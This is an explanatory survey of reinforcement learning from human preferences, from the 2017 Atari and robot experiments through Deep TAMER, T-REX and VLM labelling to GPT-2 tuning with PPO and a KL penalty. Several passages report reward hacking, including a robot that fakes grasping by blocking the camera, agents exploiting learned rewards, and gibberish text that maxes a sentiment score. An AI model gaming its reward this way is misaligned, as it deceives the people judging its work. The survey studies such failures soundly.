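The first experiments used tasks with a known reward, so the researchers could measure the agent's performance and compare training with human answers, with synthetic labels that always favoured the clip with the higher true reward, and with the true reward itself. The agent received the true reward only in the third case.

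Contractors unfamiliar with the algorithm judged the clips for six of the eight robot tasks, and one of the researchers judged the other two because time was short. The contractors' general instruction was to "select the one in which better things happen", but they also received fairly exact criteria. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was for its centre to move to the right, and the height of the centre broke ties. Before judging an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes. The experiments therefore test whether comparisons alone can teach the agent a goal that the researchers could already describe.

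On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons came close to those trained on the true reward, although their training was less stable. Human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as synthetic ones, except in the Ant task, where a four-legged robot has to walk and human answers were clearly better. The contractors had been told to prefer robots that were standing upright, which was a useful intermediate goal. The task's true reward also contained a bonus for staying upright, but it didn't help as much.

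With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward, which is odd because those labels contain no information beyond the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model learns to reward whatever usually comes before success, and that this makes the task easier to learn. Rahtz noticed something similar in Pong, where the reward model seemed to give a small reward whenever the agent hit the ball, although the game gives points only for getting the ball past the opponent. Christiano and colleagues also mention less interesting explanations, such as the scale of the rewards and the entropy bonus.

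The results on the seven Atari games were more mixed. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 synthetic labels matched or nearly matched those trained on the true reward. In Seaquest and Qbert they eventually got close but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout they never caught up, though they improved a lot. The contractors answered 5,500 questions per game. On most games, agents trained on their answers did about as well as agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. Often they did about as well as agents trained on 40 percent fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that mistakes, differences between contractors and uneven working hours may have lowered performance. If the contractors answered many questions in one burst, the answers covered only a narrow part of the agent's training.

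Training on human answers worked better than training on the true reward in Enduro, a racing game where the player must overtake other cars. An agent that drives at random almost never overtakes anyone, so it can learn very little from the score. People gave the agent credit for getting closer to the next car, and the agent trained on their answers outperformed A3C, the algorithm on which A2C is based. Another algorithm, DQN, achieved comparable results with the score alone.

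In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) lists Breakout as a second game where the system "failed to work at all". That seems too harsh for the Breakout agents trained on synthetic labels, which scored 20, or 50 with enough labels.

Each curve for human answers comes from a single run, while those for synthetic labels are averages over five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. The difference matters because reinforcement learning is unstable. Rahtz repeated a successful run three times with the same settings, on a task that only required moving a dot to the centre of a square, and only one of the repeats succeeded. The human results show that the method can work, but small differences between human and synthetic labels on any particular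 game could easily be luck.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

The method is more interesting for tasks that don't come with a reward. Christiano and colleagues taught Hopper to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. With 800 comparisons, they taught Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, to move forward on one leg in under an hour. In Enduro, they used about 1,300 comparisons to train an agent to stay level with the other cars instead of overtaking them. It did so much of the time, but did worse when the background changed.

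For comparison, OpenAI published a reward function for the backflip that its researchers had written by hand:

reward = (backward rotation) × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor power + 0.05 × backward speed)

The researchers took two hours to write the reward function by hand, more than twice as long as the comparisons took to answer. The robot trained with it did learn to flip, but less elegantly, in the researchers' own opinion based on the videos. They also answered the questions for all three of the new behaviours, so this part of the work doesn't show how well an outsider could have taught those behaviours.

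In another experiment, a robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its gripper between the object and the camera so that it only looked as if it was grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. More answers from the same camera angle would probably not have helped, because people were already rewarding what looked like success.

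Rahtz raises a different doubt about the Enduro result. A person training an agent to stay level with other cars answers enough questions to cover nearly every position the car can take on the track, so the network may have memorized which positions are good without learning anything more general. Enduro is therefore weak evidence that deep reward models generalize well to unfamiliar situations.

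### Why the questions have to continue during training

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered, training new agents with synthetic labels, 700 for the robots and 5,500 for Atari. Collecting all the labels at the beginning of training was one of the most harmful changes. In Pong, this sometimes produced agents that avoided losing points but didn't try to score. They played extremely long rallies, repeating the same sequence of movements.

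The likely explanation is that the early clips come from an agent that plays at random. It misses the ball constantly and rarely scores, so the comparisons contain much more evidence that missing is bad than that scoring is good. A reward model trained on them captures only part of the goal. As the agent improves, it gets into long rallies, which are unlike anything in the training data. Leike and colleagues explain that the reward model's predictions are unreliable in such situations, and if they are too high, the agent learns to seek those situations out. More comparisons from the random agent would not fix this unless they happened to include rallies.

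If people keep being asked to compare clips, they will soon see the rallies. They can then prefer a clip in which the agent scores, and the reward model learns to value scoring. The agent's search for high rewards thus helps people find and correct the reward model's mistakes. But Ibarz and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, still found agents that exploited errors in the learned reward.

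In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) studied the same question for language models by comparing several ways of training a model with 9 billion parameters. In the offline version, the original model writes all the answer pairs, and the researchers then fit a reward model and train the policy on it. In the online versions, the current model writes answers to 64 prompts at a time, and the researchers update both the reward model and the policy before the next batch. The best online version needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the offline version with 200,000.

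However, not all of this tenfold saving comes from the timing. The best version also uses an ensemble to estimate uncertainty and choose which answers to compare, much as Christiano and colleagues did. It also adds a small positive number to every training signal. Without this, online training eventually collapsed unless the researchers slowed down the learning. The comparisons came from a larger model trained on human feedback, not directly from people. Asghari and colleagues project that the advantage would grow to a thousandfold with a million comparisons, but have not tested this.

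### Clips, single frames and scores

Christiano and colleagues also tried replacing the clips with single frames on the robot tasks, and got much worse results from the same number of comparisons. A longer clip gives more information per answer but less per frame, so the best length depends on how long people take to judge it. With very short clips, people spend most of the time working out what is going on. Beyond a certain length, the time increases in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which this was true, which were 1 to 2 seconds long.

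In another test, a program gave the reward model the exact total reward of each clip instead of a comparison between two clips. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though they contain far less information. This is probably because the size of the rewards varies a lot during training, which makes exact totals harder for a network to predict than which of two clips is better. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better.

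Since the scores came from a program, this test doesn't cover the inconsistency of human scores, which was the main reason for choosing comparisons.

### Human time and money

The biggest change from the earlier work by Akrour and Wilson was in the tasks. APRIL and its successor handled small discrete problems and continuous ones with up to four degrees of freedom, using a linear reward on hand-made features. The simulated robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, and nobody designed features for the Atari games. Unlike in the work of Wilson and colleagues, the two clips almost never started from the same situation. One agent might already be in trouble when its clip began, so contractors were told to judge only what happened in the clip.

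Short clips kept the human time low, even though people made about a hundred times as many comparisons as in Akrour's work. The robot tasks took each contractor team about an hour or less, and an Atari game took about five hours, which cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Training the agent took a day on a machine with 16 processors and one graphics card, which cost about $25 to rent.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of comparisons would bring little further benefit, since halving it would save only $18. Leike, Martic and Legg, who all worked on the same experiments, wrote that the number would still have to fall for real-world problems. Both claims can be right, because the $18 estimate assumes a cheap simulator and a judgment that anyone can make in a few seconds. It also covers only a single successful run. Rahtz's reproduction used about $850 of computing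 time over eight months, even though it left out several parts of the original method, including the ensemble and the falling rate of questions.

### Deep TAMER: ratings instead of comparisons

A few months later, *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), from the US Army Research Laboratory and two universities, presented another way to train an agent on screen images with human feedback. It extended TAMER, an older method in which a person watches the agent live and rates what it is doing as good or bad. A network learns to predict the rating for each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating. The agent learns quickly because there is no separate reinforcement learning step.

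The first difficulty is that a rating arrives some time after the action that caused it. Warnell and colleagues assume that it can refer to anything between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, with equal probability. Each action in this window contributes

loss = w × (predicted rating − actual rating)²

where w is the probability that the person meant that action. At 20 steps per second, a single rating applies to about 76 steps.

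The second difficulty is the size of the input, two screen images with a total of 51,200 pixels. Before the person gives any ratings, an *autoencoder* trains on images from random play, learning to compress them into 100 numbers and reconstruct them. The person's ratings then train only a small network, with about 2,000 parameters, that predicts ratings from the 100 numbers. Because a person gives only about 1,000 ratings in 15 minutes, the program stores them all and trains on them repeatedly.

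After a 10-minute practice session, nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play the Atari game Bowling. On average, the agents overtook their trainers after 7 minutes, and by the end they had also overtaken a professional game tester. Six of the nine agents finished with a better score than their own trainer. The original TAMER, which uses a linear model, learned nothing useful from the images. Standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms had also done poorly at Bowling, even after days of training on the game's score.

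Warnell and colleagues point out that Christiano's method needs about 10 million simulated steps while the person is giving feedback, which requires powerful hardware and a simulator. Deep TAMER runs on an ordinary laptop and learns from what the agent does in real time, so it could in principle be used on a physical robot. But the person has to watch the whole time, which is acceptable for 15 minutes but not for a task that takes 70 hours of practice.

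The agent also doesn't plan ahead. It takes the action it expects the trainer to rate highest, so the trainer has to consider the long-term consequences. Bowling makes this fairly easy. The player chooses a position, releases the ball and can make it spin once, and the trainer sees how many pins fall 2 to 4 seconds later. When the researchers assumed a shorter delay between action and rating, the agents did worse, because people tended to wait for the pins before rating. The researchers didn't test any other games.

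Ratings can also change their meaning as the agent improves. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* describes a method called COACH, which assumes that people rate an action relative to how the agent currently behaves. People may praise a move when the agent is a beginner, then stop reacting once it makes the move every time. TAMER would treat the lack of reaction or a lower rating as a sign that the move has become worse, whereas a person comparing two clips judges both by the same standard.

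## Demonstrations combined with preferences in Atari, 2018

People can only prefer behaviour that the agent has already produced. In 2017 that behaviour started out random, and in some Atari games random play makes little progress. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player has to get past ladders, gaps and enemies to earn the first points. An agent that presses buttons at random almost never gets that far, so a person comparing two of its clips has no reason to prefer either one.

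In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2017 experiments, solved this by having an expert play first. They also wanted to save human time. They assumed that a person can make about 750 comparisons an hour. Each comparison gives at most one bit of information, and many are ties, so an hour of work gives only a few hundred bits.

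### Imitation first, comparisons second

The training has six steps:

1. A professional game tester plays three to nine episodes of the game.
2. The policy learns to imitate these episodes.
3. The policy plays the game, and an annotator compares 500 pairs of 1.7-second clips of its play.
4. The reward model trains on the answers.
5. The policy trains on the demonstrations again, now with rewards from the reward model.
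6. The policy plays and learns for 100,000 steps, the annotator compares some new clips, and the reward model trains on all the answers so far. This step repeats 500 times.

The reward model is a convolutional network much like the one from 2017, but Ibarz and colleagues used a single network instead of an ensemble of three. They tried using an ensemble to pick the clips on which its members' predictions differed. This slowed training and worked no better than picking clips at random, so they picked at random.

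The policy uses an existing algorithm, *deep Q-learning from demonstrations*. Its network estimates the return that would follow each possible action, and the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. An extra loss pushes the estimate for the expert's action at least 1 point above all the others. If the expert moved left and the network estimates 4.0 for left and 3.5 for right, the gap is 0.5 too small, and training widens it. This loss applies throughout training, so the demonstrations keep influencing the agent after the comparisons begin.

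The algorithm stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. Each time, it computes the rewards with the current reward model, so they are never outdated.

In some experiments, the program also generates comparisons from the demonstrations. It pairs each of the 1,000 clips from step 3 with a random clip of the expert and records the expert's clip as better. This triples the initial data without extra work for the annotator, but it assumes that the expert plays better.

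### Results on nine games

Six of the nine games had appeared in the 2017 experiments. The other three (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye) are hard to explore. The agent trained for 50 million steps in each game, with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 comparisons. Most of the labels were synthetic. As in 2017, the researchers hid the score and gave the agent no signal when it lost a life or the game ended.

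The table shows average scores with synthetic labels. The third and fourth columns show results with all 6,800 comparisons, and the last shows results for the same learning algorithm with the game's real score as its reward.

| Game | Expert | Comparisons only | Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels | Demonstrations and real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
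| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from more labels | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Demonstrations helped greatly in the three exploration games and in Q*bert, where an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons alone. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a clear improvement. Demonstrations also took less time to collect. The expert's recordings range from about 12 minutes for Breakout to 84 for Q*bert, while 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours.

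In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent reached only a tenth of the expert's score. When trained with the real score as its reward, it still reached only 4,640, so most of the shortfall seems to come from the learning algorithm, not the reward model. In Private Eye, adding comparisons to imitation made the agent much worse unless the program also added the automatic labels.

Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert played relatively poorly. Gradually removing the imitation loss fixed this but lowered the scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The automatic labels hurt performance in Breakout, because the expert never used the best strategy, which is to tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball around behind it.

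Ibarz and colleagues give different counts of the games in which their method beat pure imitation. In the abstract they report seven, without stating the criterion. In the results section they report all except Private Eye, which makes eight, and add that the advantage held in every condition in six games. In the discussion they report seven with about 1,000 comparisons. The counts probably use different criteria: eight games with the most favourable number of comparisons, seven with the smallest number, and six if the method has to win in every condition.

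"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" claims strictly superhuman play in only two games, Pong and Enduro. The agent's average score in Breakout was also above the expert's best score of 79, but results in that game varied a lot between runs.

### How well the learned reward matched the score

An agent can score poorly because the reward model is wrong or because the agent failed to earn the learned reward. To distinguish these causes, Ibarz and colleagues compared the learned reward with the game's own points over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. With synthetic labels, the learned reward matched the points reasonably well in most games, especially over the longer stretches.

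The size of a reward was harder to learn than its direction, because a clip worth 10 points gets the same label whether it is compared with one worth 11 or one worth 100. In Seaquest, this made the reward model undervalue rescuing divers compared with shooting enemies. The agent also never learned to surface for air. Running out of air ends the game, but for the agent the restart was part of one continuous run, and the points it gained by staying underwater to shoot outweighed the small penalty.

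Contractors also compared clips for the version with demonstrations but no automatic labels. Their answers worked better than synthetic ones only in Beamrider, and did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout and Pong, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which don't reduce the game score, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but this made it get stuck repeating the same behaviour. Contractors' ideas about useful intermediate steps can also help, as they did in Ant and Enduro in 2017.

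Between 5 and 10 percent of the answers were mistakes. When the researchers added errors to the synthetic labels at these rates, performance hardly fell in most games, but it did fall in Montezuma's Revenge. This may be because so few of that game's clips contain any points that a small number of wrong answers can outweigh the right ones.

### Freezing the reward model

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best run of each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original agent in any game, despite having a finished reward model from the start, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose throughout training while the real score collapsed, an early example of overoptimization.

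One cause they identify is that the learned reward is imprecise over short periods. For example, the reward model might give a reward when the agent is next to a key as well as when it picks the key up. The total is about right over a normal run, but an agent that stands next to the key forever collects far too much reward.

When comparisons continued during training, the agent sometimes exploited the reward model, particularly when labels were noisy, but new comparisons always corrected the problem. This works only if people can recognize the exploit, which is usually easy in an Atari game.

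Developers of language models later used the same order, with supervised fine-tuning on example answers first and comparisons second. The shared order alone doesn't show that they took it from Ibarz and colleagues, since anyone starting with a policy that can't yet do the task has to find behaviour worth comparing. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* credits Ibarz and colleagues with adding demonstrations to the 2017 method, but it surveys work on agents in games and control tasks, so it isn't evidence of a link to language models.

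In another experiment, they started the reward model from layers pretrained on a standard collection of small photographs. Unlike pretraining in later work on text, this helped only slightly in a few games.

### Learning from ranked bad examples

An agent that imitates an expert has trouble becoming better than the expert. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, avoided imitation. Their method, T-REX, starts with 12 recordings of mostly poor play, ranked from worst to best, which gives 66 comparisons. The program cuts thousands of pairs of short clips from the recordings and assumes that the clip from the higher-ranked recording is better in each pair. It fits a reward model to these pairs, and the agent then trains on the reward model without further feedback.

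A reward model that learns what makes some recordings better than others can also give high scores to play that is better than all of them. In seven of eight Atari games, the agent outscored the best recording. But the recordings came from partly trained agents and were easy to beat. In Breakout, the best recording scored 32 points and T-REX scored 221. The reported scores are also from the best of three training runs.

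In Q*bert, T-REX scored 32,346, although the best recording scored 800. The agent had found a trick it could repeat endlessly, luring an enemy over the edge of the board. None of the recordings showed this trick, and the learned reward matched the real score poorly, so the high score was probably partly luck. In Hero, the agent scored zero.

For the main results, Brown and colleagues ranked the recordings by their real scores. They also asked online workers to compare pairs of recordings. The workers' majority answers agreed with the real scores on 59 to 88 percent of pairs, depending on the game. With these answers, T-REX still beat the best recording in five of the eight games, but it scored almost nothing in Enduro, where agreement was lowest.

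T-REX did better than the agents of Ibarz and colleagues in Breakout, Q*bert and Seaquest, and worse in Beamrider, Enduro, Hero and Pong. Brown and colleagues say that those agents needed 3,400 comparisons, but Ibarz and colleagues attribute the agents' scores to the full 6,800.

### Uncertainty about a deep reward

T-REX collects no new preferences once the agent starts training, so nobody can correct the agent if it exploits errors in the learned reward. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) tried to detect such exploits by tracking how uncertain the learned reward was. Earlier researchers had done this for rewards with a few weights on hand-made features, but it seemed impractical for deep networks.

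Their method, Bayesian REX, first trains a network to reduce each screen to 64 features. The network learns from the rankings and from tasks that need no human labels, such as predicting the next screen or estimating how far apart in time two screens are. The program then freezes the network and makes the reward a weighted sum of the 64 features:

reward of a recording = w · (sum of its features over all screens)

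The sums don't depend on the weights, so the program computes them once. Testing a new set of weights then takes only a few short calculations, and a laptop can draw 100,000 plausible sets in five minutes. Like the driving studies, the method uses linear rewards, but with features that a network has learned.

In Beam Rider, Brown and colleagues tested a policy that does nothing, which keeps the game running until the emulator stops it. Its average predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four normal policies, because many plausible reward functions give a small reward for every step. However, the 5th percentile of its predicted return was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for that normal policy, so checking the pessimistic predictions would have exposed the do-nothing policy.

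The same check failed in Breakout. A policy that scored 401 points had a 5th-percentile prediction of −370, while one that never released the ball had 1.0. The good policy played unlike any of the recordings, and the method could not distinguish good unfamiliar play from bad. Adding one ranked recording of each policy fixed this, raising the good policy's prediction to 289 and lowering the other's to −13.5. It is therefore better to use low pessimistic predictions to choose what to ask a person next than to reject policies automatically.

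### Exploration instead of demonstrations

PEBBLE, the 2021 method in which the agent explores before anyone gives feedback, uses no demonstrations, because many robot tasks have no expert who could provide them. On simulated walking tasks, its agents with 1,400 synthetic labels performed as well as agents trained by the same learning algorithm on the true reward. A version of the 2017 method did not match its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 labels. PEBBLE also performed as well as training on the true reward on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer.

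Lee and colleagues taught Hopper a backflip with 50 comparisons instead of the 900 used in 2017. They made these comparisons themselves, so an outsider might need more. In another test, a simulated walker trained on the standard hand-written reward achieved the maximum score while using only one leg. With 200 human comparisons, it learned to walk on both.

Their rule for choosing questions favours pairs whose predicted answer is closest to 50:50. This rule and the 2017 ensemble rule both beat random choice on a four-legged robot. Neither rule helped on two simpler robots, which agrees with what Ibarz and colleagues found on Atari.

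### Comparisons from vision-language models

A *vision-language model* is a neural network trained on images and text. It can provide a reward directly by measuring how closely an image matches a written goal. *Preference VLM* (2025) describes this reward as too coarse for tasks that need precise movements, because it follows an expert's progress only roughly.

*RL-VLM-F* (2024) uses a vision-language model to compare two images of the agent's work. The model first describes how well each image achieves the goal. A second prompt then has it turn this description into a label, or into "no preference", in which case the program discards the pair. A person only has to write down the goal, and the rest is ordinary preference learning.

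The labels can be poor. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) had small models compare each pair of images in both orders, so a consistent model would choose the second image half the time. In all four tasks from one robot-arm benchmark, at least 80 percent of the labels favoured the second image. Ignoring the rare ties, this means the models chose the same image in both orders for at most 40 percent of the pairs. Each remaining pair got one right label and one wrong one, so overall accuracy was at most 70 percent.

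The same work limits the damage by using the labels only for a bonus on top of the task's real reward. The bonus for a step is the learned value of the new situation minus that of the old one (apart from a discount factor), so the agent loses the bonus if it goes back. Bad labels can slow the agent down, but they don't change which policy is best. With labels close to random, agents trained this way did no worse than agents trained with the real reward alone, while agents trained with RL-VLM-F did worse.

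Other researchers are trying to get more out of each query. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) has the model rank several images at once and makes the robot transparent so it doesn't block the view. *SPEAR* (2026) assumes that the model is expensive to query and may abstain, and concentrates on choosing the right questions.

### Preferences on physical robots

A physical robot can't practise for millions of steps, so researchers try to use every moment of human attention. In *OHP-RL* (2026), a person takes over when the robot is about to do something wrong, and the program treats this as a preference. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also derives preferences from interventions and tests the method on five tasks with real robots. An intervention is both a demonstration and a comparison, much like the automatic labels in Atari.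 One advantage is that the person takes over in the situation the robot has reached, while the Atari program paired clips from unrelated moments.

If a robot sets a table quickly in one run and handles the plates more carefully in another, people asked which run is better overall may disagree or contradict themselves. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people name their own criteria, such as speed or carefulness, and compare the runs on each one. A single reward model takes the name of the criterion as an additional input and otherwise learns from the comparisons in the usual way.

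The policy then learns to reproduce each recorded run given its scores on every criterion. To get a fast and careful run, the user asks for high scores on both speed and care. In one simulated test, the recordings showed fast runs to the left peg and slow runs to the right peg, and the goal was a fast run to the right peg. Across four real and two simulated tasks, Torne and colleagues report a 38-percentage-point improvement over methods that learn from overall preferences or from success alone.

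*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) replaces comparisons with labels for how a robot should do a task, such as where to grasp an object. A network learns to recognize these preferences in labelled demonstrations, then labels the demonstrations of a new task. In simulation, the resulting policy followed the requested preference 84.8 percent of the time, compared with 59.4 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. The two methods completed tasks at similar rates, 89.2 and 88.0 percent, so measuring task success alone would have missed most of the improvement.

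## GPT-2 tuned on human preferences, 2019

Most of what people want from a machine can't be shown in a two-second clip of a game. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tried the same procedure on text. They started from a 774-million-parameter version of the pretrained language model GPT-2 and trained it to continue stories in a particular style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts.

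### From clips to continuations

The researchers treated the prompt as the situation and the continuation as the behaviour. They needed no simulator, because the next situation is the old text plus one token. The reward model gives a single score to the prompt and finished continuation together, instead of scoring every step as before. This suits language, where the last word of a sentence can reverse its meaning, but the learning algorithm must then work out which tokens contributed to the score.

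Labelers, whom OpenAI hired through Scale AI, compared continuations of the same prompt, so no option had a better starting position, as an Atari clip could. They chose the best of four continuations instead of the better of two. Reading an article takes much longer than reading one more summary of it, so the extra options added little time.

### Choosing one of four

The loss extends the Bradley-Terry model to four options. If the reward model gives them scores r₁ to r₄, the predicted probability that a person picks option i is

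P(i) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄))

and the loss is −ln P(chosen option). With only two options, this is exactly the earlier formula.

Suppose the scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0. The predicted probabilities are then 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. If the person picks the first option, the loss is 0.63, and the gradient pushes that option's score up with a magnitude of 0.47 and the other three down with magnitudes of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. If the person picks the last option, the loss is 2.63 and the upward push on its score is 0.93. A choice among four options gives up to 2 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a choice between two. A full ranking of the four would give up to 4.6 bits, because it would also show how the person orders the three options not chosen.

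Ziegler and colleagues first asked labelers to rate texts from 1 to 10, but good labelers used the scale in different ways, and their ratings drifted as the policy's texts changed. When most ratings were 7 or 8, a careless worker could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy.

### A linear reward on pretrained features

GPT-2 passes a text through 36 layers. At each token it ends up with a list of 1,280 numbers, the *final embedding*, and normally uses this list to predict the next token. For the reward model, Ziegler and colleagues replaced that last step with a weighted sum:

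r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here x is the prompt, y is the continuation and h is the final embedding. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reimplements OpenAI's code, reports that the code computes a score at every token but keeps only the score at the last token, after the network has read the whole prompt and continuation. The weights w start as small random numbers and b starts at zero, so the first scores are meaningless.

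At the start, the reward is linear in a set of features, as it was in the driving studies, but the network learned all 1,280 of these features by predicting the next token on web pages, with no engineer writing them. Nobody had to specify cheerfulness as a feature, because a network predicts the next word of a customer review better if it can detect whether the customer is pleased. Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier OpenAI work in which a model trained only on prediction learned to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples.

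Training adjusts all the weights of the network, not just the new ones in the last step, so the features change and the reward does not stay linear in the original ones. To limit memorization, the program goes through the labels only once and makes small updates to the weights.

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm, Gao and colleagues made the opposite choice, freezing the pretrained network BERT and training only a small network on top of it, because they had just 2,500 rated summaries.

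The policy starts as another copy of the pretrained model. Sharing one network between the policy and the reward model would have needed less computation, and the policy training might have improved the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues tried this several times without success. They had at most 60,000 labels for the reward model but 2 million texts for the policy, and maintaining the reward model's performance took so many passes over the labels that the network memorized them.

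### The KL penalty

A reward model trained on GPT-2's texts learns only from more or less normal English. Ziegler and colleagues showed that a policy can stop writing normal English when it is trained only to maximize a score. They trained a policy to make its texts as positive as possible, using a sentiment classifier for product reviews as the reward. Whatever the prompt, the policy wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave such texts a 99.97 percent probability of being positive. An entropy bonus, which had kept the Atari agents from settling too early, only produced more varied gibberish.

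To prevent this, they penalized the policy for moving away from the reference model. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference model ρ:

KL(π, ρ) = sum over all texts y of π(y) × ln(π(y) / ρ(y))

The logarithm compares how probable a text is under the two models, and the sum averages it over the texts that the policy writes. The result is zero if the models are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*. The policy trains on the modified reward

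R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. On average, the deduction is β times the KL divergence.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible continuations, A and B. The reference model writes A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent, and the reward model gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 1.

| How often the policy writes B | Average score | KL divergence | Modified reward, β = 0.5 | Modified reward, β = 0.1 |
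|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 65% | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 0.84 |

With β = 0.5, the best policy writes B about 65 percent of the time, and always writing B is no better than leaving the reference model alone. At 65 percent, B's score after the deduction is 1 − 0.5 × ln(0.65/0.20) = 0.41. Continuation A has a score of 0, but the policy writes it less often than the reference model does, so its deduction becomes a bonus of 0.41. Because the two totals are equal, shifting further in either direction brings no improvement. With β = 0.1, the policy should write B almost every time. The problem has an exact solution for any number of texts, and direct preference optimization later used that solution.

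Doubling both scores would have the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues therefore shift and rescale the reward model so that its scores for the reference model's texts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Two runs with the same β could end up at quite different distances from the reference model. For the story tasks, the program therefore adjusts β by up to 2 percent at a time to keep the distance near a fixed target, 10 nats for one style and 6 for the other. At 10 nats, a typical 24-token text is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, which is a factor of only about 1.5 per token.

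Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep continuations coherent and on topic, while the labelers judged their style. This works only to the extent that the reference model is itself coherent.

### How PPO updates the policy

The learning algorithm is *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had developed for robots and games. In outline, one round of training on text has four steps:

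1. The policy writes continuations for a batch of 512 or 1,024 prompts.
2. The reward model scores them, and the program subtracts the KL penalty.
3. As with the Atari agents, the program compares the outcome with a prediction, which here comes from an extra output of the policy network called the *value function*. The difference is the token's *advantage*.
4. The program adjusts the probability of each token according to its advantage. It goes through the batch four times, then discards it.

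Repeated passes are risky because the texts come from the policy as it was before the update. PPO therefore stops rewarding changes beyond a certain size. For each token, let the *ratio* be its new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the text. The program maximizes the average of

min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

where *clip* replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Take a token that had a probability of 0.10, and let ε be 0.2. If its advantage is positive, raising its probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but going higher adds nothing. If the advantage is negative, the benefit of lowering it ends at 0.08. The minimum matters when a probability has moved in the wrong direction: in that case, the unclipped term applies and the token gets the full correction.

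Schulman and colleagues tested PPO's clipping rule on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that an untrained policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without any limit on the updates. With a KL penalty instead of clipping, the best average was 0.74. That penalty measures distance from the previous policy, which changes with every batch, while the penalty in the language experiments measures distance from a fixed reference model. Clipping alone can't replace the fixed reference, because thousands of small updates can still lead the model to produce gibberish. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still describes PPO with the same clipped formula and a learned value function.

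### Happy stories and vivid stories

For the story tasks, Ziegler and colleagues first trained GPT-2 further on a collection of books. The policy continued excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens with 24 tokens of its own. Labelers chose the most positive and happy continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other.

Labelers preferred the policy trained on 5,000 choices to the untuned model on 88 percent of excerpts for happiness and 86 percent for vividness. Policies trained on 20,000 choices were no better. In one excerpt, three people walk up to a constable at the counter of a police station, and in all three published samples from the trained policy, the constable smiles at them.

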